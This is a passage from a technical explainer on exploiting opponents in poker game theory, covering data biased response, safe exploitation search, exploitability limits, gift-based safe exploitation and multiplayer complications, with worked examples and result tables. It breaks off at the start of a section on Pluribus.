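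The trouble came from situations where the model had little or no data. If the researchers had never seen the opponent act in a situation, the model defaulted to a call, and the response tried to exploit that assumed habit. Even a million hands of the opponent playing against itself produced a useless model, because the opponent rarely reached many of the situations that mattered. The researchers had to collect data from games against a player who never folded, which brought the opponent into many more of those situations.

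Their solution, called data biased response, sets a separate level of trust for each information set. In the modified game, the opponent's probability of making move a at information set I is

P(I) × (model's probability of a) + (1 − P(I)) × (freely chosen probability of a).

P(I) depends on n, the number of times the player has seen the opponent act at I. One of the rules that Johanson and Bowling tested is

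P(I) = P_max × n / (s + n),

where P_max is the highest trust allowed and s controls how quickly trust grows. If n is zero, the player ignores the model in that situation and prepares for the worst.

Suppose player 2 uses this rule against the timid bluffer, with P_max at 1 and s at 10, and has observed player 1's play with winning hands as often as with losing hands. After six observations of each, trust reaches 6/16, which is above 1/3, so player 2 starts calling every bet of 1. After 16 of each, trust reaches 16/26, which is above 3/5, so player 2 also starts folding to every bet of 2. Player 2 therefore waits for more evidence before making the riskier adjustment.

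A data-biased response would also have avoided the costly bluff by Ganzfried and Sandholm's adaptive program, because it would not have relied on the opponent folding in situations where there was little data.

Johanson and Bowling found data biased responses useful with every amount of data they tried. With only 100 or 1,000 observed hands, the responses won very little more than an equilibrium strategy, but they were only slightly more exploitable as long as P_max was below 1. They also won money when built from the opponent's games against itself. However, under one simple rule, which gave full trust after a single observation, the responses did worse against the real opponent as P_max rose. Rules that required about ten observations for full trust avoided this problem.

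These tests had the unrealistic advantage of revealing both players' cards after every hand, even when someone folded. In ordinary poker, a count of observations would include guesses about hidden cards and so overstate how much the player knows.

### Adjusting during a hand

A player using a restricted Nash response or data biased response has to recompute the strategy for the whole game whenever the model of the opponent changes. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea only to the rest of the current hand. Its method, safe exploitation search, starts from a blueprint strategy and an estimate of the opponent's current range.

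For each hand the opponent might hold, the program calculates how much a new strategy improves on the blueprint, assuming that the opponent plays perfectly from then on. It then chooses the strategy that maximises

α × (average improvement over the estimated range) + (1 − α) × (smallest improvement against any hand).

If α is zero, this is max-margin solving, which does not use the estimated range. As α rises, the program relies more on the estimate. It finds the solution with a gadget game in which a hidden chance event determines how the opponent gets a hand. With probability α, the hand is drawn from the estimated range, and otherwise the opponent may choose any hand.

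The program can therefore use the opponent's earlier mistakes as evidence about the cards, but it still plays the rest of the hand as if the opponent will make no more.

In the Coin Toss game, player 2 guesses the side of a coin that only player 1 has seen. Under max-margin solving, player 2 guesses heads 5/8 of the time. Suppose player 2 believes that 90% of the coins still in play are heads. Under safe exploitation search, player 2 still guesses heads 5/8 of the time for α up to 5/9, and always guesses heads for higher α. If the belief is wrong, player 1 can average 0.75 against a player who always guesses heads, compared with 0.50 against the blueprint.

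The example shows that the method's name is misleading. Safe exploitation, in the strict sense, guarantees at least the value of the game on average over the whole match, for example by risking only what the opponent has already given away. Liu and colleagues' method allows a loss and tries to keep it within a bound. They prove that the new strategy's exploitability is at most

E + 2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α).

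E is the lowest exploitability that any change to the subgames could achieve, and Δ measures the error in the blueprint's estimates of each hand's value. τ is the largest relative difference between the estimated range and the equilibrium range. When α is zero, the last term is 2Δ, as in max-margin solving.

The bound is weakest against the opponents most worth exploiting, because it depends on how far their ranges are from equilibrium. If the program estimates that the opponent is three times as likely as an equilibrium player to hold some hand, τ is at least 2, and the bound applies only if α is below 1/5.

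Liu and colleagues tested the method in Leduc hold'em and in Flop Hold'em, which has only the first two betting rounds of Texas hold'em. They compared it with a version that also used the model to predict the opponent's later moves in the hand. The table shows results against an opponent whose play was fairly close to equilibrium, with a small error added to the model. All four columns show winnings or losses per hand on the same scale.

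| α | Cards only: winnings | Cards only: exploitability | Cards and later moves: winnings | Cards and later moves: exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 29 | 5.2 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 28 | 1.6 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 42 | −27.2 | 134 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 55 | −88.9 | 981 |

Using the model only to estimate the cards increased winnings slightly when α was 0.3, without making the program more exploitable. Predicting later moves with the same slightly wrong model turned a profit into a heavy loss.

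This is evidence against using a doubtful model to predict more mistakes in the same hand, but the test favored the cautious method. Liu and colleagues created their opponents by randomly shifting the probabilities of an equilibrium strategy at separate information sets, so one mistake didn't help predict another, as it tends to with human players.

The method also needs less computing time than restricted Nash response. When Liu and colleagues gave each ten seconds per round in Flop Hold'em, restricted Nash response could not find a good solution. With about 190 seconds, it won a similar amount but was still much more exploitable than the method.

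### A stricter limit

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) object in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that safe exploitation search can leave a program more exploitable than its blueprint. Their alternative maximises the average improvement across the estimated range, but rejects any strategy that does worse than the blueprint against even one hand. In the Coin Toss example, player 2 would guess heads 3/4 of the time, and player 1 could then average 0.50, no more than against the blueprint.

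Ge and colleagues call this property adaptation safety and illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the blueprint throws paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. It loses 1/4 per throw on average to an opponent who always throws scissors. If the player instead throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the player wins 1/4 per throw on average from that opponent and is no more exploitable than before.

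In tests, the stricter method was less exploitable than the blueprint in both Leduc hold'em and Flop Hold'em, even when the estimated range was badly wrong. It won about as much as safe exploitation search in Leduc hold'em and more in Flop Hold'em.

The strict limit leaves little room to exploit an opponent if the blueprint is already an equilibrium strategy. In the clairvoyance game, the limit would prevent player 2 from calling every bet of 1. The method gains most when the blueprint has flaws, as it does in full-size poker.

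### Checking the response before playing it

Li and Huang let the player choose a limit on exploitability in advance and check every new strategy against it. In Leduc hold'em, where they set the limit at 0.15 chips per hand with an ante of 1, their program works as follows:

1. **Count the opponent's moves.** The program starts with an equilibrium strategy. It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups, according to the betting round, the strength of the hand and whether the opponent faces a raise, and tracks 30 frequencies, such as how often the opponent folds in each group. If the cards stay hidden, it divides the observation among the hands the opponent could hold.
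2. **Test for a real deviation.** For each frequency, the program computes a confidence sequence, which is a range of plausible values that narrows as data arrive. Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every hand would eventually produce a false alarm, but a confidence sequence allows for repeated checks. The program accepts a deviation only if the whole range lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Against a fixed opponent, and under some simplifying assumptions, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5%.
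3. **Build a cautious model.** The program assumes the smallest deviation that the range allows. If an equilibrium player would raise 20% of the time and the range runs from 45% to 75%, the model raises 25 percentage points more often than equilibrium, not 40.
4. **Compute a response.** The program solves the modified game from the data biased method at one of several levels of trust between 0 and 0.9.
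5. **Check its exploitability.** The program calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against the new strategy. It plays the strategy only if the result is within the limit, and otherwise tries a lower level of trust.

In a match of 800 hands, the program repeats steps 2 to 5 six times, raising trust by at most two levels each time. The check takes about 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute a response.

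The check does not use the opponent model, so the limit holds even if the model is wrong. The program may respond to a weakness that doesn't exist and win less as a result, but its average loss relative to equilibrium stays within 0.15 chips per hand. That is still a large allowance, because a perfect opponent could win up to 120 extra chips over 800 hands.

Li and Huang tested the program against 24 opponents. Twelve played an equilibrium strategy with one or two glaring mistakes, and the other twelve deviated from it slightly in many situations. The table shows each method's average gain over equilibrium in the last fifth of the match and the highest exploitability of any strategy it used.

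| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin flip between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with trust fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | Not measured |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the program tested a suspected weakness by playing a best response to it in one hand out of ten. It switched to that response in every hand only after the test hands had proved profitable. Against three opponents the tests stayed inconclusive, and the program lost money on the test hands for the whole match.

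Li and Huang's program won about six times as much as the all-or-nothing rule, but only 18% of what it would have won with perfect knowledge. Most of its advantage came from the restricted response, since a fixed trust level of 0.5 did almost as well. But nobody could have known in advance that 0.5 would stay within the limit. In a smaller test with six of the opponents, a fixed level of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248.

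### An opponent who feigns a weakness

An opponent can fake a weakness to exploit any program that responds to weaknesses, a danger that Ge and colleagues call "being taught and exploited". Li and Huang tested their program against an opponent that showed a serious weakness until the program began to exploit it, then switched to a best response to whatever the program was playing.

With the limit, the program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over the match. Without it, the same program lost 1.25 per hand, and more than 3 on some hands. Over 800 hands, that comes to about 7 chips with the limit and 1,000 without it.

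In another test, the opponent knew the program's strategy throughout and always played a best response. The program's worst average loss on any hand was 0.0633, exactly the exploitability it had calculated before playing. Without the limit, it lost 1.79 per hand. Across all the tests, which covered three kinds of adaptive opponent and 12,000 hands, the program's average loss never exceeded its calculated exploitability by more than a small rounding allowance.

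A limit on losses makes baiting less profitable but still worth trying. In the clairvoyance game, a limit of 0.10 per hand would let player 2 call at most 43% of bets of 2, instead of the equilibrium 33%. Player 2 would then gain 0.05 per hand while player 1 bluffed with every losing hand, and lose 0.10 per hand if player 1 stopped bluffing. With no limit, those amounts would be 1/3 and 2/3. Player 1 still wins back twice as much per hand as it loses while baiting, but the limit makes both amounts less than a sixth as large.

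### How much evidence a small deviation needs

The program's main weakness is that it needs a lot of data. Suppose an equilibrium player makes some move 10% of the time and the opponent makes it 28% of the time. Li and Huang estimate that confirming this difference takes about 1,000 observations. The program requires the whole range of plausible values for the opponent's frequency to be at least 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Since the difference here is 18 points, the range must extend less than 8 points either side of the observed frequency. By their formula, it extends about 23 points either side after 100 observations and about 7 after 1,000.

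An 800-hand match gives only 40 to 155 observations per group. The next table shows how many of the opponents with small, widespread deviations the program began to exploit in longer matches. The larger version of Leduc hold'em has five card ranks instead of three.

| Length of match | Leduc hold'em | Larger Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| 800 hands | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 2,400 hands | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
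| 5,000 hands | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

In the larger game, the program gained an average of only 0.007 chips per hand even in the longest matches, while a best response would have gained 0.38.

Glaring mistakes can also go unconfirmed if they are rare. Li and Huang tested three opponents in the larger game who made such mistakes in a situation that seldom arose. A best response would have gained at least 1.30 chips per hand from each of them, but the program gained nothing in 800 hands. The program treats even a move that no equilibrium player would make as just one more observation of how often the opponent makes that move.

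In a match of two or three hundred hands, this program would mostly play an equilibrium strategy against an opponent with small weaknesses. A human player could act sooner by using experience of how other people play, which the program doesn't use.

A player can instead act before confirming any particular deviation. Davis, Waugh and Bowling (2018), in *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints*, also calculate confidence intervals for an opponent's behaviour, but use them all at once. They compute the best reply to the most harmful strategy that fits the data. The intervals allow for hidden cards, and as hands accumulate, the reply approaches a best response to the opponent's actual strategy.

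With 99% confidence intervals, this method beat an equilibrium strategy in Leduc hold'em after fewer than 100 observed hands on average, and consistently after fewer than 200. Narrower, lower-confidence intervals sped up learning later on but gave poor and erratic results at first. However, the experiment included only one opponent, and its data came from playing randomly without ever folding, which would be expensive in a real match.

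Davis and colleagues' method protects against uncertainty about an opponent's fixed strategy, but not against the opponent changing strategy after the player has collected the data. Li and Huang's exploitability check could add that protection in small games, because it works for any strategy the player might use.

In full-size poker, the calculation is too large to do exactly, and gadget games can't easily replace it. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) explains that the usual gadget games can ensure that a strategy has not become more exploitable, but can't measure how much more exploitable it becomes when a player deliberately accepts some risk. Its proposed method instead keeps the parts of the game that the program has already solved, so the calculation grows as the hand goes on.

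## Can a player exploit mistakes and keep the full equilibrium guarantee?

A player can exploit an opponent and still average at least the value of the game, but only by risking no more than the opponent's mistakes have already given away. This approach, called safe exploitation, starts with nothing at risk and lets the player risk more only when the opponent makes costly mistakes. A fixed limit on exploitability instead lets the player take the same risk in every hand, so the possible losses add up over a match.

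### An allowance that shrinks

An early attempt came from McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*. They call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. In each round, their algorithm picks the ε-safe strategy that does best against its opponent model. It then updates the limit:

new ε = old ε + f + (strategy's average result against the opponent's actual move) − (value of the game).

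The term f is a free allowance that shrinks as the match goes on. McCracken and Bowling set it to β/t in round t, where β is the gap between the value of the game and the worst possible result. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win, β is 1, so the player may risk one point in the first round. The allowances add up to about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, and the player's expected total loss can't exceed that. The possible loss per round approaches zero as the match gets longer but never reaches it, so the guarantee holds only in the limit.

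McCracken and Bowling tested the algorithm on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition. A 25th player, which threw at random as equilibrium requires, finished 20th. When they used each program's predictions in their algorithm, 15 of the 24 scored significantly better and none scored significantly worse. The five programs that had lost points overall before the change all gained points after it. Weak programs improved most, because their predictions were wrong most often.

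### What counts as a gift

Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that no method could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023). Ganzfried and Sandholm disproved their own conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Their method lets the player risk only gifts, meaning the expected winnings the player has gained from the opponent's mistakes.

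An opponent's strategy offers a gift if the player has an equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the player averages more than the value of the game. Goldman and Tucker's theorem implies that a strategy offers a gift exactly when it sometimes includes a plan that no equilibrium uses, which is Ganzfried's definition of a mistake.

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent cannot give gifts. The only equilibrium strategy is to choose each throw with equal probability, which averages zero against any strategy. Even an opponent who always throws rock is therefore playing a best response to it and loses nothing on average.

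No other method avoids this. Suppose a player starts throwing more paper after seeing ten rocks in a row. An opponent can throw ten rocks without losing on average, throw scissors once, and then throw at random for the rest of the match. The player loses on average in the scissors round and averages zero in every other round, so their expected total is below the value of the game.

The same argument applies to excessive bluffing in the clairvoyance game. It costs player 1 nothing against an equilibrium player 2, so player 1 can use it to lure player 2 away from equilibrium. An over-bluffer who makes no other mistakes never gives player 2 anything to risk, so player 2 cannot pursue the available 1/3 per hand and keep the full guarantee, even after 10,000 hands of evidence.

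Only player 2 can receive gifts in this game. Player 1 gives something away by checking a winning hand or betting 1, but player 2 earns the same by calling or folding against equilibrium bluffing.

### Why lucky winnings don't count

Treating any money won so far as safe to risk breaks the equilibrium guarantee. Suppose a player throws at random in the first round of rock-paper-scissors and, after a win, risks the point by throwing rock in the second. An opponent who knows this will throw paper. The player averages zero in the first round. In the second, the player loses a point after a first-round win, which happens one time in three, and averages zero otherwise. The player's expected total over the two rounds is therefore −1/3.

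The first-round win was luck, and equally likely first-round losses balance it. If the player gives back lucky wins but cannot recover unlucky losses, the total falls below zero.

In the clairvoyance game, player 1's bluff is not a gift if player 2 calls a bet of 2 one time in three, because bluffing then costs player 1 no more on average than checking. This holds even when player 2 calls the bluff and wins 2.50.

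### A ledger over six hands

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithm Risk What You've Won in Expectation keeps a running total of gifts, k, which starts at zero. Before each hand, the player chooses the strategy that earns the most against the opponent model among those with an exploitability of at most k. After the hand, the player updates the fund:

new k = old k + u − v.

Here v is the value of the game to the player, and u is the average result of the player's strategy against an opponent who makes the observed move with the observed cards but plays perfectly with any other cards.

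The ledger below applies this rule to the clairvoyance game, where v is −1/3 for player 2. Player 2 suspects that player 1 is a timid bluffer, who bets 2 with every winning hand and 1 with every losing hand. Player 2 sees player 1's cards after every hand, even after folding.

| Hand | Player 2 calls bets of 1 | Player 2 calls bets of 2 | What player 1 does | Player 2's cash result | Change in fund | Fund |
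|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Bets 1, losing hand | −0.50 (folds) | +1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | Always | 1/3 | Bets 2, winning hand | −2.50 (calls) | 0 | 1/6 |
| 3 | Always | 1/3 | Bets 1, losing hand | +1.50 (calls) | +1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | Always | 1/9 | Bets 1, losing hand | +1.50 (calls) | +1/3 | 5/6 |
| 5 | Always | Never | Bets 2, winning hand | −0.50 (folds) | −1/6 | 2/3 |
| 6 | Always | Never | Bets 2, losing hand | −0.50 (folds) | −2/3 | 0 |

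In the first hand, player 2 plays the equilibrium strategy that does best against a timid bluffer. If player 1 then bets 1 with a losing hand, they lose 5/6 on average, which is 1/3 more than they would lose by checking. Only half of that 1/3 goes into the fund, because the rule assumes that player 1 would have played a winning hand perfectly, and half of all hands are winning ones.

After two hands, player 2 has lost 3.00 in cash but has 1/6 in the fund, exactly enough to cover calling every bet of 1. By the fifth hand, the fund covers a full best response to the timid bluffer.

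In the sixth hand, player 1 makes a large bluff that the model did not predict. The bluff empties the fund, so player 2 has to return to an equilibrium strategy. With these cards and bets, adapting still earned player 2 an average of 2 more in total than equilibrium play by both sides would have. Keeping the first hand's strategy throughout would have reduced that gain to 1.

The guarantee has a short proof, which Jeary and Turrini also use for their versions of the algorithms. The fund can't fall below zero, because no hand can reduce it by more than the strategy's exploitability, which never exceeds the fund. In each hand, the average change in the fund is no larger than the player's average gain over the value of the game. The player's average total gain is therefore at least the average final fund, which can't be negative.

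### When to spend the fund

Ganzfried and Sandholm's other two main algorithms wait until they can safely play a full best response instead of adjusting a little at a time. The last column of the table shows when each algorithm would first depart from equilibrium against the timid bluffer.

| Algorithm | What the fund must cover | First departure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk What You've Won in Expectation | Any adjustment, for one hand | After one losing hand |
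| Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible | A full best response, for one hand | After four losing hands |
| Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation | A full best response in every remaining hand | About 11 hands before the end of a 100-hand match |

Risk What You've Won in Expectation starts exploiting mistakes earliest, but it has to find the best strategy within a new limit before every hand. Jeary and Turrini point out that this takes more computation than an ordinary best response, so the second algorithm may be more practical.

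The player can spend the fund on any weakness, even one that adds nothing to the fund. Suppose player 2 has good reason to think that player 1 bluffs too much, but the fund is empty. If player 1 then checks a winning hand, the fund grows by 1/3. In the next hand, player 2 can use it to call a bet of 2 two thirds of the time instead of one third. If player 1 bluffs again, the bluff loses more than a check would, and the fund grows by another 1/6. If player 1 bets a winning hand, the fund drops back to zero.

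Hidden cards slow the fund's growth. If player 2 folds to a bet of 1 and never sees player 1's hand, player 2 can count only the smaller of the two possible gifts and still keep the guarantee. For an equilibrium player 2 who calls two thirds of these bets, that smaller gift is zero, because betting a winning hand costs player 1 nothing. If player 2 calls 5/9 of them, the rate in Ganzfried's observable perfect equilibrium, each bet of 1 adds 1/18 to the fund whatever player 1 holds. Three such bets would add enough to cover calling every bet of 1 in the next hand.

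### Bait has to be paid for

A deceiver can't profit on average from this kind of player, because the player reacts only to mistakes that cost something. Suppose player 1 bets 1 with a losing hand as bait, in the same situation as the first hand in the ledger. The bet costs player 1 an average of 1/3 and adds 1/6 to player 2's fund. In the next hand, player 2 calls every bet of 1, so player 1 earns 1/3 more than usual by betting 1 with a winning hand. But player 1 has a winning hand only half the time, so the trap earns 1/6 on average, half of what the bait cost. The fund is then empty, and player 1 has to make another losing bet to repeat the trap.

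A deceiver loses nothing by making extra bluffs, but these add nothing to an empty fund, so player 2 doesn't react to them. With a fixed limit, a deceiver can keep taking the allowed amount in every hand once the deception has worked. This is why Li and Huang's program lost slightly to an opponent who feigned a weakness.

Safe exploitation, however, risks the gifts an opponent has already made, all of which an equilibrium player would keep. It guarantees only that the player will average at least the value of the game, and an equilibrium strategy might have won far more than that from the same weak opponent.

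### Results in enlarged versions of Kuhn poker

Jeary and Turrini tested slightly adapted versions of the three algorithms in two larger forms of Kuhn's three-card game. One has six cards, and the other has three cards and four bet sizes. In both, the program acted first and played 1,000 hands against each of four opponents, and the researchers repeated every match 40,000 times. The opponents follow the types in Ganzfried and Sandholm's 2015 paper:

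- **Random:** chooses every move at random.
- **Sophisticated:** stays within 0.2 of near-equilibrium probabilities at each decision.
- **Dynamic:** plays at random for 100 hands, then plays a best response for the other 900.
- **Equilibrium:** plays a near-equilibrium strategy throughout.

The next table shows the program's average result per hand, in antes, in the game with four bet sizes. The program started from a near-equilibrium strategy for the full game, whose value to the first player is −0.0556.

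| Program's method | Random | Sophisticated | Dynamic | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exploitation | 0.239 | −0.027 | −0.018 | −0.056 |
| Full exploitation near the end | 0.321 | −0.027 | −0.029 | −0.056 |
| Full exploitation when possible | 0.445 | −0.018 | −0.007 | −0.055 |
| Risk what you've won in expectation | 0.583 | −0.010 | +0.002 | −0.056 |

Risking expected winnings more than doubled the program's profit from the random player. This approach also did best against the dynamic opponent, which gave the program gifts by playing randomly for 100 hands and then tried to exploit it. The program that waited until near the end to exploit did worse against this opponent than one that never exploited at all, because it risked its saved gifts on a best response to mistakes the opponent no longer made. It still finished well above the value of the game, so the guarantee held.

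The sophisticated opponent is closer to a competent human, and the gains against it were much smaller. In the six-card game, risking expected winnings improved the result only from −0.0376 to −0.0360. Most of this opponent's errors were probably either choosing actions in the wrong proportions or making mistakes that lost little, so they left the player little to risk.

### Starting from a flawed strategy

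Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game, v, with v′, the worst average result the player's starting strategy can have. The fund then consists of gains over v′, and the player averages at least v′ over the match. Jeary and Turrini call this property prime-safety.

A worse starting strategy therefore gives the player more room to exploit opponents. An opponent adds to the fund by failing to find the most damaging reply, even without making a mistake in the equilibrium sense. Jeary and Turrini adapted a strategy from the three-card game to the six-card game, which gave a v′ of −0.098. The adapted strategy won 0.036 per hand from the random player on its own and 0.481 with the fund. A program that used the same method but started from near-equilibrium won 0.270.

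A bad strategy is still a poor starting point for exploitation. In the game with four bet sizes, a strategy built for only one size had a v′ of −0.297, more than five times the loss that equilibrium play allows. Exploitation improved its result against the dynamic opponent from −0.223 to −0.155, but the near-equilibrium strategy lost only 0.018 without exploitation.

Ge and colleagues also measure safety relative to the starting strategy, but without a fund. Their rule, adaptation safety, rests on the argument that a player who already accepts a certain risk by using a flawed blueprint gives up nothing by accepting the same risk while exploiting an opponent.

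This lets a player exploit some frequency mistakes without any gifts. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the player switches from favouring paper to favouring rock against an opponent who always throws scissors. If that opponent was baiting the player and now throws paper, the player loses 1/4 per throw on average, the same amount the opponent would have won by always throwing scissors against the blueprint. The bait gains the opponent nothing, but the player was already exploitable before switching.

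Ge and colleagues also tested their program with an outdated model of an opponent who had since moved closer to equilibrium. The program outperformed safe exploitation search and a version of restricted Nash response in both Leduc hold'em and Flop Hold'em.

### How the guarantees compare

In the next table, T is the number of hands, v is the value of the game to the player, and v′ is the worst average result of the starting strategy. The limit ρ is the most the player agrees to risk in any one hand.

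| Method | Lowest average total over the match |
|---|---|
| McCracken and Bowling | Tv, minus the sum of the free allowances |
| Ganzfried and Sandholm | Tv |
| Jeary and Turrini | Tv′ |
| Ge and colleagues | Tv′, with no single hand averaging below v′ |
| Li and Huang | T(v − ρ) |
| Guo | T(v′ − ρ) |

*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes another kind of guarantee. Its algorithm keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's, and with high probability it averages more than the value of the game. This can let a player exploit an otherwise sound opponent who takes some actions too often or too rarely, but the protection depends on the set containing the opponent's strategy. If the opponent feigns a weakness and then switches, the new strategy may be outside the set.

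Jeary and Turrini's guarantee is looser than Ge and colleagues' for individual hands. It lets a player risk more in one hand than the starting strategy ever would, as long as gains from the opponent's earlier mistakes cover the extra risk. Under Ge and colleagues' guarantee, those mistakes can improve the player's estimate of the opponent's range but never permit the extra risk.

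## Does the answer change with three or more players?

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a minimum average result against every opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, the player gains whatever the opponent loses, but with a third player, someone else may collect it. One opponent's mistake can also cost the player money.

Nash equilibria still exist in poker games with three or more players, and at an equilibrium no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But a player can count on the equilibrium result only if all the others play their parts of the same equilibrium.

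### A mistake that helps a third player

Morton (1997), in *Going Too Far & Implicit Collusion*, describes a hand of limit hold'em with one card still to come. The leader has a pair of kings. The chaser wins if the last card is one of nine hearts, the caller wins with any of four other cards, and the leader wins with the remaining 29 of the 42 unseen cards.

Suppose the pot holds 6.5 bets, the leader bets one and the chaser calls. The third player can pay 1 bet for a 4/42 chance of winning 8.5 bets. Calling loses 4/42 of a bet on average, so the third player should fold.

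If the caller pays anyway, the leader wins an extra bet with 29 cards but loses a pot of 8.5 bets with four others. The leader's average result therefore changes by (29 − 34)/42, or −5/42 of a bet. The chaser wins an extra bet with nine cards, a gain of 9/42. The caller's mistake costs the leader more than it costs the caller, and the chaser gains both amounts.

In a reply to Morton, Jazbo Burns gave a general rule. Let a, b and c be the numbers of cards that win for the leader, the chaser and the caller, and let p be the pot after the first two have put in their bets. Calling is a mistake if p is below (a + b)/c, but it hurts the leader if p is above a/c. As long as the chaser and the caller can each win, some pot sizes meet both conditions. In this hand, those are pots of 5.25 to 7.5 bets, measured before the leader bets. Morton's limits are one bet higher because they are based on 46 unseen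 cards.

Morton judges the call with all the cards visible, so it may not be a mistake in the equilibrium sense. Another participant, Erik Reuter, questioned how often such hands occur. If a fourth player were drawing to a lower heart flush that could never win, that player's calls would help the leader. Still, the example shows why a player with several opponents can't assume they will profit from every mistake an opponent makes.

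### Equilibria that don't fit together

Players can also get poor results when nobody makes a mistake. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced. There are infinitely many such equilibria, so if each player works one out alone, their chosen points will probably not be evenly spaced.

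The same problem arises in a very small poker game. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) studies a version of Kuhn's game with three players and four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Players can check or bet one chip, and after a bet the others can only call or fold.

They found infinitely many equilibria, in all of which player 1 checks first. Player 2 can then bluff with the two lowest cards up to a quarter of the time. If β is the higher of player 2's two bluffing rates, the average results in chips per hand are:

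- Player 1: −(1/2 + β)/24
- Player 2: −1/48
- Player 3: (1 + β)/24

Player 2 moves money from player 1 to player 3, without losing any, by bluffing more often and adjusting the rest of the strategy to match. The first two rows of the table show the extremes. In the last row, each player follows an equilibrium strategy, but the strategies come from different equilibria.

| Strategies | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
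|---|---|---|---|
| Same equilibrium, player 2 never bluffs with the two lowest cards | −0.021 | −0.021 | +0.042 |
| Same equilibrium, player 2 bluffs with each a quarter of the time | −0.031 | −0.021 | +0.052 |
| Different equilibria | −0.021 | −0.031 | +0.052 |

In the last row, player 2 sometimes calls with the 2 to catch player 3 bluffing with the 1. Player 3 is following an equilibrium without this bluff, so the call always loses. Player 2's average loss is 50% larger than in any of the equilibria, even though no player has made a move that equilibrium rules out.

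Player 2 can avoid this by bluffing equally often with the two lowest cards. Szafron and colleagues show that this maximizes player 2's worst-case payoff, but only if the other players also choose strategies from this family of equilibria.

Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found a similar transfer in an even smaller game and suggested that it could matter in repeated play. For example, Player 2 could use it to punish one opponent or reward another without losing anything.

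### Less safety and less data

Without the two-player guarantee, the safety argument for ignoring mistakes is weaker, but safe exploitation is also harder. The gift-based methods for two players let a player risk what the opponent has lost through mistakes. In Morton's hand, the caller's mistake loses the caller 4/42 of a bet, but it also leaves the leader 5/42 of a bet worse off, so the leader has no gain to risk.

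Learning about opponents also takes more hands. In a three-player game, a player who models each opponent separately in each position needs six models, and each hand provides data for only two. With six players, the same approach needs 30 models, and each receives data in only one hand out of six. A player could combine data from different positions, but would have to assume that each opponent has similar weaknesses in all of them.

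### Modelling two opponents at once

Opponent modelling can still beat equilibrium play in a small game. Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, tested a Bayesian program in three-player Kuhn poker. It works as follows:

1. For each opponent in each position, the program draws ten possible strategies at random from a distribution centred on an equilibrium strategy. Before drawing them, it moves probabilities near 0 or 1 to about 5% or 95%, so that it doesn't rule out mistakes.
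2. After each hand, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every pair of strategies that the two opponents might be using.
3. For the first 100 hands, it plays an equilibrium strategy. After that, it plays a best response to its average model of each opponent.

The other players were three exact equilibrium strategies and ten programs that students had written for a class. Some of the student programs used neural networks or opponent models, and some could change strategy during a match. Each group of three played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, with the same cards for each order.

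The researchers then repeated the experiment with a prior centred on random play. The table shows average winnings in thousandths of a chip per hand.

| Player | Equilibrium-based prior | Random-play prior |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program | 48 | −54 |
| Equilibrium strategy, no bluffs as player 2 with the two lowest cards | 37 | 47 |
| Equilibrium strategy, bluffs with 1/8 of them | 35 | 44 |
| Equilibrium strategy, bluffs with 1/4 of them | 30 | 40 |
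| Best student program | 34 | 46 |
| Worst student program | −172 | −175 |

The Bayesian program won clearly more than any other player when it used the equilibrium-based prior. Two student programs also beat one of the equilibrium strategies. With the random-play prior, the Bayesian program finished second to last, probably because few of its ten samples resembled competent players.

The program did not need many hands to learn. It did about equally well when it started exploiting at any point in the first 200 hands, and starting after that reduced its winnings. But these figures are averages across the whole field, so they don't show how much of its advantage came from the weakest programs.

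The method also needs much more computation with more players. Sampling more strategies improved the results, but the program has to go through every combination of samples across opponents. With ten samples per opponent, that is 100 combinations against two opponents and 100,000 against five.

Finding an equilibrium to start from is also difficult, because researchers know of no efficient method for multiplayer games in general. Three-player Kuhn poker is still used to test new methods, including the one in Ganzfried's *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026).

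### Pluribus

The program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019 without adapting to any of them. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested it in two formats, with these results after a correction for luck:

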